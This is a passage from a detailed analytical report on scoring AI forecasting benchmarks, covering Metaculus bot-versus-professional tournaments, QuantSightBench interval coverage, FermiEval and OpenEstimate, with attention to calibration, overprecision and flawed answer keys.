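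| Format and measure | Public knowledge | Better forecaster | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, threshold at the centre: Brier score | 0.250 | 0.191 | 23% |
| Yes/no, threshold two standard deviations up: Brier score | 0.0222 | 0.0202 | 9% |
| Four equally likely ranges: ordinary Brier score | 0.750 | 0.658 | 12% |
| Four equally likely ranges: ordered Brier score | 0.208 | 0.162 | 22% |
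| Best guess within 0.1 of the outcome | 8.0% | 9.9% | 2% |
| Best guess within 1 of the outcome | 68.3% | 78.9% | 33% |
| Full distribution: CRPS | 0.564 | 0.451 | 20% |

The common scale doesn't work in general, because the same forecaster achieves anywhere from 2% to 33% of the possible improvement, depending on the question format. A model that scored the same on this scale for yes/no questions and for exact numbers would know far more about the numbers.

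Three of the measures agree closely: the yes/no question with a central threshold, the ordered Brier score and CRPS. They agree because the last two are built from yes/no scores at several thresholds, and because this forecaster's main advantage is estimating the centre better. They would stop agreeing if her advantage were knowing the right spread, which a question with a central threshold can't measure.

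A more reliable comparison would use the same numbers in both formats. If ForecastBench's quantile and yes/no questions cover the same data, a model's quantiles will imply a rough probability that each number rises. Researchers could score that probability and the model's separate yes/no answer against the same outcome, using the same rule. The questions would be equally hard, so any difference between the two scores would come from the answer format.

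## Metaculus tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters

Since early 2025, Metaculus has given AI systems yes/no, multiple-choice and numeric questions in the same tournaments and scored all three types with versions of the log score. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, so the results can suggest whether AI systems do better against them in one format than in another. The results can't establish this conclusively, because the questions themselves also differ between formats.

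### How the tournaments work

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus released a new question every two hours and gave the bots an hour and a half to answer it. A bot is a program that typically searches for news, asks one or more language models the question and submits a forecast. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the platform, had three days to answer each of 99 questions, a roughly random third of the total. The bots answered these questions in the last hour and a half of the three days, and neither side could see the other's forecasts. The professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots worked separately.

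Metaculus then combined ten bots into a team. Picking the ten that did best on the shared questions would have given the team credit for luck, so Metaculus picked those with the highest total scores on the other 198 questions. On each shared question, it compared the two teams with

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b/p)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and p is the probability that the professionals gave to it. A positive score means the bots did better. Suppose the bots give an event 60% and the professionals give it 75%. If it happens, the bots score −22. If it doesn't, they score +47, because they gave 40% to what happened and the professionals gave only 25%. An average of −20 on such questions means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did.

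On numeric questions, b and p are the heights of the two teams' density curves at the outcome.

Metaculus combines a team's forecasts differently for each question type. For yes/no questions, it takes the median probability. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to one. For numeric questions, it averages the members' density curves.

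Averaging a team's probability curves can produce a less confident forecast than taking the median of its members' yes/no answers. Suppose every bot's distribution for a price has a standard deviation of 15 cents, and the bots' central estimates are spread around $4.25 with a standard deviation of 15 cents. If the question is whether the price will be above $4.10, the median bot answers 84%. The average of the curves has a standard deviation of 21 cents and implies only 76%. The team therefore gives different answers in the two formats even though each member is consistent. If the members' distributions are too narrow, the extra width improves the team's numeric forecasts but not its yes/no forecasts. The effect is larger for a team whose members disagree more, which may be the bots, since the professionals had three days to talk.

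### Scores by question type

Metaculus introduced numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score for each season whose results Metaculus broke down by question type, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Season | Yes/no | Multiple-choice | Numeric | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −37.5 (24) | −8.7 (20) | −17.7 (96) |
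| Second quarter of 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −32.9 (17) | −23.2 (21) | −20.0 (93) |
| Spring 2026 | −2.51 (63) | −5.02 (9) | +3.47 (21) | −1.25 (99) |

The new formats changed the overall score enough to give the misleading impression that the bots were falling behind. In the last two quarters of 2024, when every question was yes/no, the bots scored −11.3 and −8.9. Their overall score then dropped to −17.7, but they scored −9.8 on that quarter's yes/no questions, about the same as before. As Metaculus suggested at the time, the multiple-choice questions could account for the drop.

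The change in the mix of question formats explains very little of the later improvement. With the same mix as in spring 2026, the bots would have scored about −18.7 overall in the second quarter of 2025 instead of −20.0. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026, and they improved in all three formats. In the summer 2026 tournament, the bots scored −0.26 overall, which Wilson found to be statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked bots and people individually, professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

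The averages by question type leave out a few questions. In spring 2026, there were 27 numeric questions, but the published average covers only the 21 continuous ones. The other six were presumably discrete, with answers restricted to a limited set of values. The overall score implies that the bots averaged about +1 on those six, which would make their average about +2.9 for all 27. In the first quarter of 2025, the three types account for only 92 of the 96 questions, and the bots must have averaged about −39 on the missing four. If all four were numeric, the numeric average would have been −13.7 instead of −8.7.

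### Are bots worse at multiple-choice questions?

The bots scored lowest on multiple-choice questions in all three seasons. Some of this probably comes from the scale of the log score. A forecaster who starts from an even spread and then learns the answer gains 69 points (100 × ln 2) on a yes/no question and 139 points (100 × ln 4) on a four-option question. If the bots fell short of the professionals by a fifth of that amount in both formats, they would score −14 on yes/no questions and −28 on four-option questions. Their actual scores in the second quarter of 2025 were close to this, at −14.8 and −32.9, so they may not have found multiple-choice questions especially difficult that quarter. In the first quarter, however, their multiple-choice deficit was almost four times their yes/no deficit, more than the difference in scale would explain.

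Chance could account for much of the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the overall spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the scores varied this much within each type, the 95% intervals would be roughly

- −7 to +2 for yes/no questions
- −19 to +9 for multiple-choice questions
- −5 to +12 for numeric questions.

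All three intervals include zero, and they overlap heavily. When the three seasons are combined, with more weight on the less noisy ones, the bots score about 10 points lower on multiple-choice questions than on yes/no questions, with a standard error of about 5. This is suggestive, but multiple-choice scores probably vary more than yes/no scores, and if so, the standard error should be larger.

The consistent ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern first appeared in the first quarter of 2025, so only the two later seasons are a test of it. If question type made no difference, multiple-choice questions would still come last in both about one time in nine. The true chance is somewhat higher because multiple-choice questions had the smallest sample both times, and averages from small samples are more often extreme.

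Still, the bots' weakness on multiple-choice questions could plausibly be real. One bot maker told Metaculus that language models tended to forecast in steps of 5 or 10 percentage points, even when the prompt asked for steps of one. On a question with eight options, such a model must give most of the unlikely options either 0% or 5%, and rounding distorts small probabilities the most, as it did for the superforecasters. A bug unrelated to judgment may also have contributed. In the second quarter of 2025, it affected the code that many bots used to read multiple-choice answers, and Metaculus had to relaunch eight questions.

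### Are bots better at numeric questions?

Spring 2026 was the only season in which the bots beat the professionals on any question type. The earlier seasons show no consistent advantage on numeric questions, so this result is not enough to conclude that AI systems are now better than people at forecasting numbers. The bots' numeric score was 1.1 points higher than their yes/no score in the first quarter of 2025, 8.4 points lower in the second quarter, and 6.0 points higher in spring 2026.

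Numeric scores are also on a different scale. Suppose the professionals have the right distribution and the bots use a normal distribution centred too low, as in the earlier 70-against-60 example. The bots would average −2.2 points on a yes/no question about the threshold, with a standard deviation of 20, and −3.7 on the numeric question before any rescaling, with a standard deviation of 27. If their distribution instead had the right centre but was 20% too narrow, they would average −5.8 on the numeric question, with a standard deviation of 40, and zero on a yes/no question with the threshold at the centre. A numeric average can therefore differ from a yes/no average because numeric scoring is more sensitive, because the bots make an error that affects scores in only one format, or because numeric scores are noisier. Metaculus gives no confidence intervals for its numeric averages because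 the samples are small and the scores aren't normally distributed.

The numeric and yes/no questions also covered different topics. The spring tournament's numeric questions included the petrol price from the earlier example and the number of vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Its yes/no questions included whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March. A program can look up past petrol prices and Tesla deliveries and calculate how much they usually change, but there is no such series for OpenAI's first share sale. Good Judgment made the same complaint about ForecastBench's dataset questions. If the spring result reflects a real advantage, it may be in forecasting regularly published statistics rather than in giving numeric answers.

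Metaculus could separate the effects of format and topic by also writing a yes/no version of each numeric question and having half the bots answer each version. According to Metaculus, some of the yes/no questions in 2024 were numeric or multiple-choice questions that it had reworded, but the bots didn't also answer the original versions.

In spring 2026, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the shared questions, a clearer advantage than the average scores showed. If each team had an equal chance of winning each question, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The average scores were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

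However, the more accurate team doesn't necessarily win more questions. Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening, and one team forecasts 80% while the other forecasts 90%. The overconfident team wins by 12 points when the event happens, which is four times out of five, but loses by 69 points when it doesn't, so on average it loses by 4.4 points. The professionals' 64% may therefore reflect somewhat more confidence than the bots had, rather than better forecasting. Forecaster A had the same kind of advantage in the petrol example.

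### Spikes on whole numbers

Some bot makers answered the question about aircraft deliveries with "porcupine" distributions, which have a separate spike at each whole number. These forecasts were honest. The log score is proper, unlike the flu contest's multibin score, and Airbus can't deliver half an aircraft. The professionals surely knew that too, but they had to shape a curve by clicking on a screen, and drawing 151 spikes that way would be tedious. Bots submit their distributions through software. Metaculus therefore considers the higher score from the spikes an advantage that doesn't depend on skill.

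Spikes half a unit wide would double a bot's density at every whole number and add 69 points to its score on a question. If the whole bot team did this on one of 21 numeric questions, its numeric average would rise by 3.3 points, almost as much as its lead in spring 2026. If only one of the team's ten members did it, averaging the curves would limit the rise in the team's density to 10%, adding about 9.5 points on that question and less than half a point to the average.

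After Metaculus converted it to the discrete type, the aircraft question had 152 possible outcomes, one for each number from 0 to 150 and one for anything higher. Each outcome gets a single probability, so forecasters can no longer raise their scores by making a spike narrower. The discrete type is designed for questions with at most 200 outcomes. Metaculus converts a continuous question when it discovers the problem, so its numeric scores are free of the effect only if it finds every case.

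Discrete questions still suit a bot that can describe an uneven distribution. The maker of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, told Metaculus that the bot builds numeric and discrete forecasts from percentiles and spikes. On a discrete question, a spike can express a real belief about one number, such as zero when a count is likely to stay there.

### Rejected forecasts and software errors

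Each numeric question has a lower and an upper bound, and Metaculus's software rejects a forecast that puts almost no probability between them. Without this rule, a single mistake could produce an enormous negative score. Metaculus points out that the rule also keeps bots from being penalized for their worst numeric forecasts. The website doesn't let people enter forecasts that bad either, so people and bots have the same protection, but whichever group makes more of these mistakes benefits more.

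When the software rejects a forecast from one member of a ten-member team, Metaculus averages the other nine. This raises the team's score on that question by at most 100 × ln(10/9), or 10.5 points, because even a forecast with all its probability in the wrong place would lower the average curve at the outcome by no more than a tenth. If this happened on one numeric question in five, it would raise the team's numeric average by no more than about 2 points. That could account for part of the bots' lead in spring 2026, but it makes their −23.2 in the second quarter of 2025 look slightly worse, since they scored that badly even with the benefit of rejected forecasts.

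Rejections were probably more common in 2025. In the second quarter, the prompt for Metaculus's own bots didn't include the bounds, and three of those bots were on the team that faced the professionals. Metaculus later changed the prompt to handle bounds better. None of its bots made the spring 2026 team, but other makers can use its code as a template. Some of the improvement on numeric questions may therefore come from better instructions and code.

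Bot makers' own accounts suggest that many numeric errors were of this kind:

- One maker told Metaculus that a bug had left too little probability outside the bounds on questions where the answer could fall there, which "cost us a lot".
- Another told Metaculus that its biggest loss came from getting millions wrong on a numeric question.
- A third said that 97% of its bot's attempts at yes/no questions produced a valid forecast, but that about 30% of attempts at numeric and multiple-choice questions failed.

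The third maker's typical error message came from quantiles that fell when they should have risen, from 27.9 at an earlier quantile to 25.3 at the 90% quantile. No distribution has such quantiles, so the model's answer was inconsistent, much like the linked yes/no answers that Paleka and colleagues tested. A numeric question reveals this fault immediately, which a single yes/no question can't do. But the fault appears as a technical failure that the bot's software may catch and retry, so it may never affect the score.

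The way a bot asks its model for a distribution can also affect its results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises eleven analyses by Metaculus, reports that several successful bot makers in fall 2025 thought the template bot handled numeric questions poorly. One of them got better results by asking for a mean and a standard deviation instead of percentiles. This is one maker's experience, but it matches the human experiments in which people gave different distributions depending on how researchers asked for them. A benchmark that collects percentiles might therefore rank models differently from one that collects means and standard deviations.

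### Different leaders for different formats

The ranking of individual bots also depended on the question type. In the first quarter of 2025, a simple bot that Metaculus ran with OpenAI's o1 model came first overall. When Metaculus counted only yes/no questions, other makers' bots took the top places. That ranking looked more like the one from the previous quarter, when every question was yes/no.

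Metaculus's *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) lists a hobbyist's bot, Panshul42, as the winner. But Metaculus's own bot, which used OpenAI's o3 model, led on multiple-choice questions, and a bot from Lightning Rod Labs led on numeric questions.

Chance alone would probably have produced different leaders for different question types, though these bots may also have been better suited to different formats. Only about 73 of that quarter's 348 questions were numeric, and about 73 were multiple-choice. In spring 2026, with 297 questions, the top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and their confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide on average. With a quarter as many questions, the intervals would be about twice as wide, or 17 points, which is about three times the difference between the best and worst of the ten. The same bot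 leading on the same question type for several seasons would be better evidence of specialisation.

Leaderboards that add up scores also reward answering every question. One bot maker told Metaculus that their bot had done badly on multiple-choice questions early in the quarter, so they stopped it from answering them. They later thought this was probably a mistake. A bot that skips a format gets no points from it, so its overall rank depends partly on which questions its maker chose to have it answer.

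### Recalibrating the bots' probabilities

Head-to-head scores don't show whether a team loses because it is badly calibrated or because it can't tell which events will happen. Recalibration can help to separate the two. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts a stated probability p into a new probability p′ with

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

An analyst chooses a and b to fit past forecasts and their outcomes. If a is less than 1, the forecasts become less extreme, and if b is negative, they all move toward No. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, for example, 90% becomes 81% and 50% becomes 43%. As long as a is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so any improvement comes from calibration, not better discrimination.

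When Metaculus applied this method to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025, their Brier scores improved by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.001). If recalibration removed all the calibration error on yes/no questions, the typical gap between a stated probability and the actual frequency was about 13 percentage points beforehand (the square root of 0.016). That is similar to the gap for Gemini 3 Pro in Bosse and colleagues' test.

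The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions doesn't mean that the bots were better calibrated on them. When a question has many options, most of them are unlikely, and the Brier score hardly changes when a small probability is wrong. If a bot overstates all odds by about 60%, it gives 61% to an event with a 50% chance, and correcting this improves the expected Brier score by 0.013. It gives 15% to an option with a 10% chance, and correcting that improves the option's expected score by only 0.0025, a fifth as much. The gains in log score, multiplied by 100 as in the head-to-head score, would be closer, at about 2.6 points for the first correction and 1.1 for the second.

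The gains may not carry over to newer models. The forecasts came from early 2025, when only 20% of the second quarter's yes/no questions resolved Yes and one maker called its bot's bias toward Yes a major problem. A correction fitted to those forecasts would lower most probabilities. That would make forecasts less accurate if a newer model no longer had the bias or if more questions resolved Yes, as 33% did in spring 2026. Makers who answered Metaculus's survey after the spring tournament disagreed about whether to adjust their models' probabilities at all.

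## Interval forecasts of numbers: QuantSightBench, FermiEval and OpenEstimate

One way to test whether a forecaster's distributions are too narrow is to ask for 90% intervals and count how many contain the outcome. This is a more direct test of width than a bot's numeric score in a Metaculus tournament, which doesn't show whether its distribution was too narrow or in the wrong place. Qin and Andriushchenko used the interval test in April 2026 with QuantSightBench, a set of 1,000 questions about numbers in the news. They adapted Chandak and colleagues' method of writing questions from news articles, but kept only numeric questions, which Chandak and colleagues had removed.

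The outcomes date from September 2025 to January 2026, and the training data of all eleven models ended before that period. Each model answered in three settings: with the question alone, with a short background text, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles. The main results come from the search setting.

### Coverage and the log interval score

No model came close to covering 90% of the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. Two open-weight models, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, covered 62.7% and 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error for a calibrated model would be about one percentage point, so chance can't explain these shortfalls from 90%. If the errors followed a normal curve, Gemini's intervals would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to cover 90% of the outcomes, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times as wide.

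The models were therefore overprecise, as people usually are. Qin and Andriushchenko didn't test human forecasters, so QuantSightBench can't show whether people would do better on these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's finding of likely parity with superforecasters covers only yes/no questions.

Qin and Andriushchenko also scored the intervals with the log interval score, which adds the width of the interval to 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, both measured in natural logarithms. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives an interval of 100 to 200. If the outcome is 220, its score is ln 2 + 20 × ln(220/200), or 2.6. If the outcome is 400, its score is 14.6. If the model answered in thousands and the outcome is 200,000, its score is 138.9. Coverage counts each of these as one miss.

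Large misses probably account for much of the models' average scores. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32. A calibrated forecaster whose errors are normally distributed on the log scale averages 4.1 times the standard deviation of those errors, so she would score 7.32 if outcomes typically differed from her central estimate by a factor of about six. Few numbers in the news are that unpredictable. If a model gets 3 answers in 100 wrong by a factor of a thousand, those three add about 4.1 to its average.

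This can explain why coverage and the log interval score rank models differently. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 74.6% of outcomes, slightly less than GPT-5.4's, but its log interval score was clearly better. Qin and Andriushchenko think GPT-5.1 was better at placing its intervals around plausible values. It may also have made fewer mistakes with units. The two models' coverage differs by seven questions in a thousand, and confusing millions with billions on a similar number of questions could decide which model has the better log interval score.

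Yes/no questions would hide many of these mistakes. A question about whether the silver deficit will exceed 100 million ounces gives the forecaster the unit and a rough idea of the size. A forecaster who must give an interval gets the unit at most, so the format tests whether she knows the scale of the number as well as how precisely she knows it.

### Lower coverage for large numbers

Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Several models' intervals contained less than half of these large answers. Gemini 3 Pro's average log interval score for the large answers was 23.7, about what a model would get if every outcome were more than three times the top of its interval.

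Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. That is plausible, but two features of the comparison exaggerate the drop. First, small answers are often whole numbers. An interval of 2 to 4 contains three of the nine or ten likely answers, and a forecaster who can't narrow it to 2.3 to 3.8 may have to cover more of them than she intends.

The other is that the researchers grouped the questions by outcome, which makes even a calibrated forecaster's intervals look too narrow at the extremes. Suppose such a forecaster gives the same 90% interval, 30,000 to 100,000, on a hundred similar questions. About five of the outcomes will be above 100,000. Those five go into the group for large numbers, where her coverage is zero. The effect is smaller when the questions range from fractions to millions, as they do here, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Grouping the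 questions by the model's median forecast would avoid the problem, and the prompt already asks for a median.

### Reasoning effort, search and the stated confidence level

Four models answered with the background text at different levels of reasoning effort. The table gives coverage, with the log interval score in brackets.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% (7.43) | 78.4% (6.97) | 76.0% (7.42) |
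| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% (7.45) | 69.7% (7.05) | 72.6% (6.74) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% (8.35) | 71.4% (8.12) | 72.7% (7.80) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% (8.62) | not available | 65.0% (8.29) |

More reasoning effort helped three of the four models on both measures. This mostly contradicts Nel's conclusion, drawn from yes/no questions, that extended reasoning harms calibration. Changing the effort of a single model is a better test than Nel's comparison of different models.

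Qin and Andriushchenko report that the background text generally improved both measures and that the search tool improved them further, mainly for open-weight models. But the search tool didn't improve coverage for every model. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 74.6% of outcomes with the tool and at least 76.0% at every effort level with only the background text. Sonnet 4.5's covered 68.0% with the tool and at least 69.9% without it. These differences are small and may be due to chance. If they are real, the articles may have led the models to narrow their intervals more than any improvement in their estimates justified, which would be overfitting to detail.

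Coverage also fell as models searched more, from about 86% after one round of searching and reasoning to 65% after five. Models set their own number of rounds and probably use more on hard questions, which could explain the drop even if searching does no harm. An experiment that assigned the number of rounds at random could separate the two explanations.

In another comparison, the researchers left "90%" out of the prompt. Without a stated level, GPT-5.4's coverage was 68.2% and its log interval score was 11.44. With one, they were 75.3% and 7.32. Claude Opus 4.6's coverage was 67.0% without a stated level and 73.6% with one. The lower figures aren't a fair measure of overprecision, since a model that isn't told which level to use may be giving a 70% interval. They are more useful as a warning to readers about ranges given without a stated level. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1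 about Montreal's population in 2027, its answer included an unrequested "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, which a reader could easily take for a near-certainty.

GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also gave 80% and 95% intervals. They widened their intervals when asked for more confidence, but not enough, and the gap between requested and actual coverage was largest at 95%.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Researchers can't reliably extend this comparison by giving the same questions to later models, because training data from after September 2025 may contain the answers. On Metaculus's numeric questions, its bot team scored slightly better than the professionals in spring 2026, which suggests that AI systems have continued to improve. But the team's averaged curves are wider than its members' own, so this result is weak evidence about whether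 any single model still gives intervals that are too narrow.

### Questions with known or wrong answers

Qin and Andriushchenko give three example questions, and none is a sound test of forecasting. One asks how much climate finance developed nations agreed to provide each year by 2035. UN Climate Change announced the answer, $300 billion, in *COP29 UN Climate Conference Agrees to Triple Finance to Developing Countries* (2024) on 24 November 2024, more than nine months before the period the questions cover.

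Another question is how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India Flight 171. The answer is 260, and The Week's *DNA test identifies last victim of Ahmedabad plane crash* (2025) gave that figure on 28 June. The toll could have changed after that, but not by much, because officials had identified all the victims. A model with the search tool might have found the authorities' earlier estimate of 270, which The Star's *Air India crash* (2025) mentions. The question therefore tests whether a model can find the latest report and recognise that the figure is nearly final.

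The third example, on the silver supply deficit in 2025, has the wrong answer. The benchmark's figure of 117.6 million ounces was a forecast from April 2025, published in the Silver Institute's *Green Economy and Artificial Intelligence Contributed to the Record High* (2025). By November the institute had lowered its estimate to 95 million, according to Informist's *Silver Forecast* (2025), and Informist's *Structural Deficit* (2026) puts the final figure at 40.3 million. The language model that wrote the question probably found the April forecast in a later article and mistook it for the outcome.

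A model that predicted the silver market well would do badly on this question. An interval of 30 to 60 million ounces contains the real figure, but the benchmark gives it a log interval score of 14.2 (lower is better). Someone who had read the April forecast and answered 110 to 125 million would score 0.13. If the benchmark used the real deficit, the first interval would score 0.7 and the second 20.2.

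Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that a model could answer from recall. Three examples chosen for a paper aren't a random sample, so they don't show how many such questions remain. But the effect on coverage is easy to calculate. If a share r of the questions have known answers, then

Measured coverage = r × coverage of known answers + (1 − r) × coverage of real forecasts

If 30% of the answers are already known and Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contain 98% of them, its coverage on real forecasts is 71%, not the measured 79%. If half are known, it is 60%. Errors in the recorded answers can instead lower measured coverage. If one recorded answer in ten is wrong and falls outside the interval, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's coverage drops from 90% to 81%, only two points above Gemini's. The measured figures could therefore make the models look better or worse than they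 are.

Known answers could also produce two of the benchmark's other patterns. A model would find the Air India figure in one search and stop, which would raise coverage after a single round. The second pattern is that all the models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, when their errors were larger. Qin and Andriushchenko take this as a sign that models have some sense of their own uncertainty. But a mix of looked-up answers with tiny intervals and real forecasts with wide ones would produce the same pattern, even if a model couldn't distinguish easy forecasts from hard ones. Checking a random sample of the thousand questions by hand would show how much known answers affect these results.

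### FermiEval: intervals that stop widening

Some tests avoid these problems by asking about facts that are hard to look up. They measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but not how well it forecasts. FermiEval, the test in *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), uses Fermi problems from a school science competition, such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. The answers are powers of ten, and a model gives an interval by naming two whole-number exponents. The researchers used 500 questions to fit their corrections and another 500 to test them.

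On average, 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence barely changed how often they did. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. When its 99% intervals missed, they were off by about three powers of ten on average, according to a rough calculation from its interval score.

The test was hard for these models, which were small and inexpensive and had to answer in fewer than 256 tokens (roughly 200 words). The answer key also contains errors. One published example asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania and gives the answer as 10¹³. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 millimetres across, so the correct answer is more than 3 × 10¹⁴. Errors in the key lower every model's coverage, but they would have to be very common to explain coverage of 65%.

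Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with a method called conformal prediction. For each of the 500 practice questions, they calculated how far the answer y lay outside the model's interval from L to U:

s = max(L − y, y − U)

This value is negative when the answer is inside the interval. They then sorted the 500 values from lowest to highest. For 99% intervals, they took the 496th value, which only four exceed, and moved both ends of every new interval outward by that many powers of ten. If the value were 6, an interval of 10³ to 10⁵ would become 10⁻³ to 10¹¹.

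The method guarantees at least 99% coverage on average, as long as the new questions resemble the practice ones. It reduced the interval score by about 25% for 90% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals. But it widens every interval by the same amount, however well the model can answer the question. The guarantee is also harder to rely on for forecasts, because next year's questions may differ from last year's in ways that affect the errors.

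Another method estimates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to different exponents as the first token of its answer. For GPT-4o mini, this raised the coverage of 90% intervals from 63% to 85%, and of 99% intervals from 64% to 90%, so the next-token probabilities were less overprecise than the intervals the model wrote. In a test by Li and colleagues, however, written probabilities looked better than next-token ones.

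To explain why coverage stops rising, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model perceives only part of its own distribution each time it answers. They call this a perception tunnel. The tunnel contains a share β of the total probability and falls in a random place, and the model treats what it sees as the whole distribution. An interval that covers 1 − α of the visible part then covers

Coverage = β × (1 − α)

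With β at 0.65, the theory predicts that 90% intervals will cover 58.5% of true values, 95% intervals 62% and 99% intervals 64%. GPT-4o mini's results are close to these figures but don't show the predicted steady rise. The theory resembles the naïve sampling model of human judgment, in which a person's interval is too narrow because she recalls only a few cases. Her "100%" interval would cover 65% of true values if she recalled between four and five cases.

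The theory also implies that asking repeatedly will reveal the rest of the distribution, if the tunnel falls in a different place each time. To get a 90% interval, a researcher could ask for one 200 times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that these values approach the right quantiles of the underlying distribution, whatever the size of the tunnel. But the method works only if repeated answers vary, and when Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions to GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of the answers were identical. The proof also assumes that the underlying distribution is correct.

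### What two endpoints leave out

FermiEval asked for intervals at several confidence levels, which show more than a single interval because a 90% interval doesn't show how the probability is spread inside it. In the petrol example, Forecaster B's 90% interval ran from $3.803 to $4.297, and the chance of a price above $4.10 was 37%. Another forecaster could give the same endpoints, with 5% beyond each, and put that chance anywhere from 5% to 95%. Both would get the same interval score, even if they gave opposite advice to someone who cared whether the price would exceed $4.10.

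The endpoints also don't show how far beyond them the outcome might go. A forecaster who expects $4.35 if the price exceeds $4.30 can give the same interval as one who expects $6. Neither coverage nor the interval score tests the central estimate directly. QuantSightBench collects a median with each interval, so using the weighted interval score from the flu contests to score all three numbers would at least partly fill this gap.

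### OpenEstimate: full distributions

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked for whole distributions. Its questions cover 178 averages and proportions calculated from three large datasets, on US job postings (Glassdoor), company funding (PitchBook) and health (NHANES, a US government survey). Most are for groups defined by one to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Most of the answers have probably never been published.

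The model chooses a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and states its parameters. It can get these parameters wrong for reasons unrelated to its judgment. For a lognormal distribution, it must enter the logarithm of the median, and the prompt includes a warning that entering 30 for a median of $30 gives a median of about $10 trillion. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got units wrong so badly that Renda and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

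OpenEstimate compares each model's distributions with a simple statistical baseline. The baseline is a distribution for a group's average, calculated from only five records drawn at random from that group, such as five job postings. The CRPS ratio is the model's CRPS divided by the baseline's, averaged over many random draws. A ratio below 1 means that the model's estimates were better than those calculated from five records.

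| Model | Company funding | Health | Job postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

Only one of the fifteen ratios is below 1, and only slightly. The columns aren't comparable because the baseline is much more accurate for some datasets than for others. Suppose a model's estimates are calibrated and typically 20% off. If salaries vary by 25% around their average, the baseline of averaging five postings is typically 11% off, and the model's ratio is 1.8. If company funding varies by 300%, the average of five companies is typically 134% off, and the same model's ratio is 0.15. So the ratios near 1 for company funding don't mean that the models knew more about companies than about salaries.

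Comparisons with larger samples support this reading. O4-mini's central estimate of a salary was closer to the truth than the average of five postings 37% of the time, and closer than the average of 30 postings only 9% of the time. For company funding, its estimate was closer about half the time against samples of either size. A few enormous companies probably determine the average, and even a sample of 30 usually misses them.

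In the health data, o4-mini's central estimate beat the five-person sample 74% of the time, but its CRPS ratio was above 1. A few large errors or overly narrow distributions could cause this. Units may also matter. If the researchers averaged the raw CRPS over all the health questions, as their formula for the baseline does, a question about a cholesterol level near 200 would count far more than one about a disease rate between 0 and 1. Bosse and colleagues found the same problem with epidemic forecasts.

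Full distributions also show which way the models erred. If a model is calibrated, a quarter of the true values fall in each quarter of its distribution. For every model, too many fell in the lowest quarter, so the models tended to guess too high. For company funding, too many fell in both the lowest and the highest quarter, so the distributions were too narrow. The best models needed about three standard deviations on each side to contain 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated normal distribution needs 1.28. But for salaries, the distributions tended to be too wide. Overprecision in language models is common but not universal, and a benchmark's mix of subjects affects how much of it appears.

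The models' distributions were still useful as a starting point. Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distribution with five real records. For all three datasets, the result was closer to the truth in about 70% of cases than an estimate from the same records alone.

OpenEstimate also compared asking GPT-4o and o4-mini for a distribution's parameters directly, for five quantiles, and for a mean and a standard deviation. The choice made little difference to accuracy or calibration. This is better evidence than the Metaculus bot maker's report that a mean and a standard deviation worked better than percentiles, but it covers only two older models and no forecasts.

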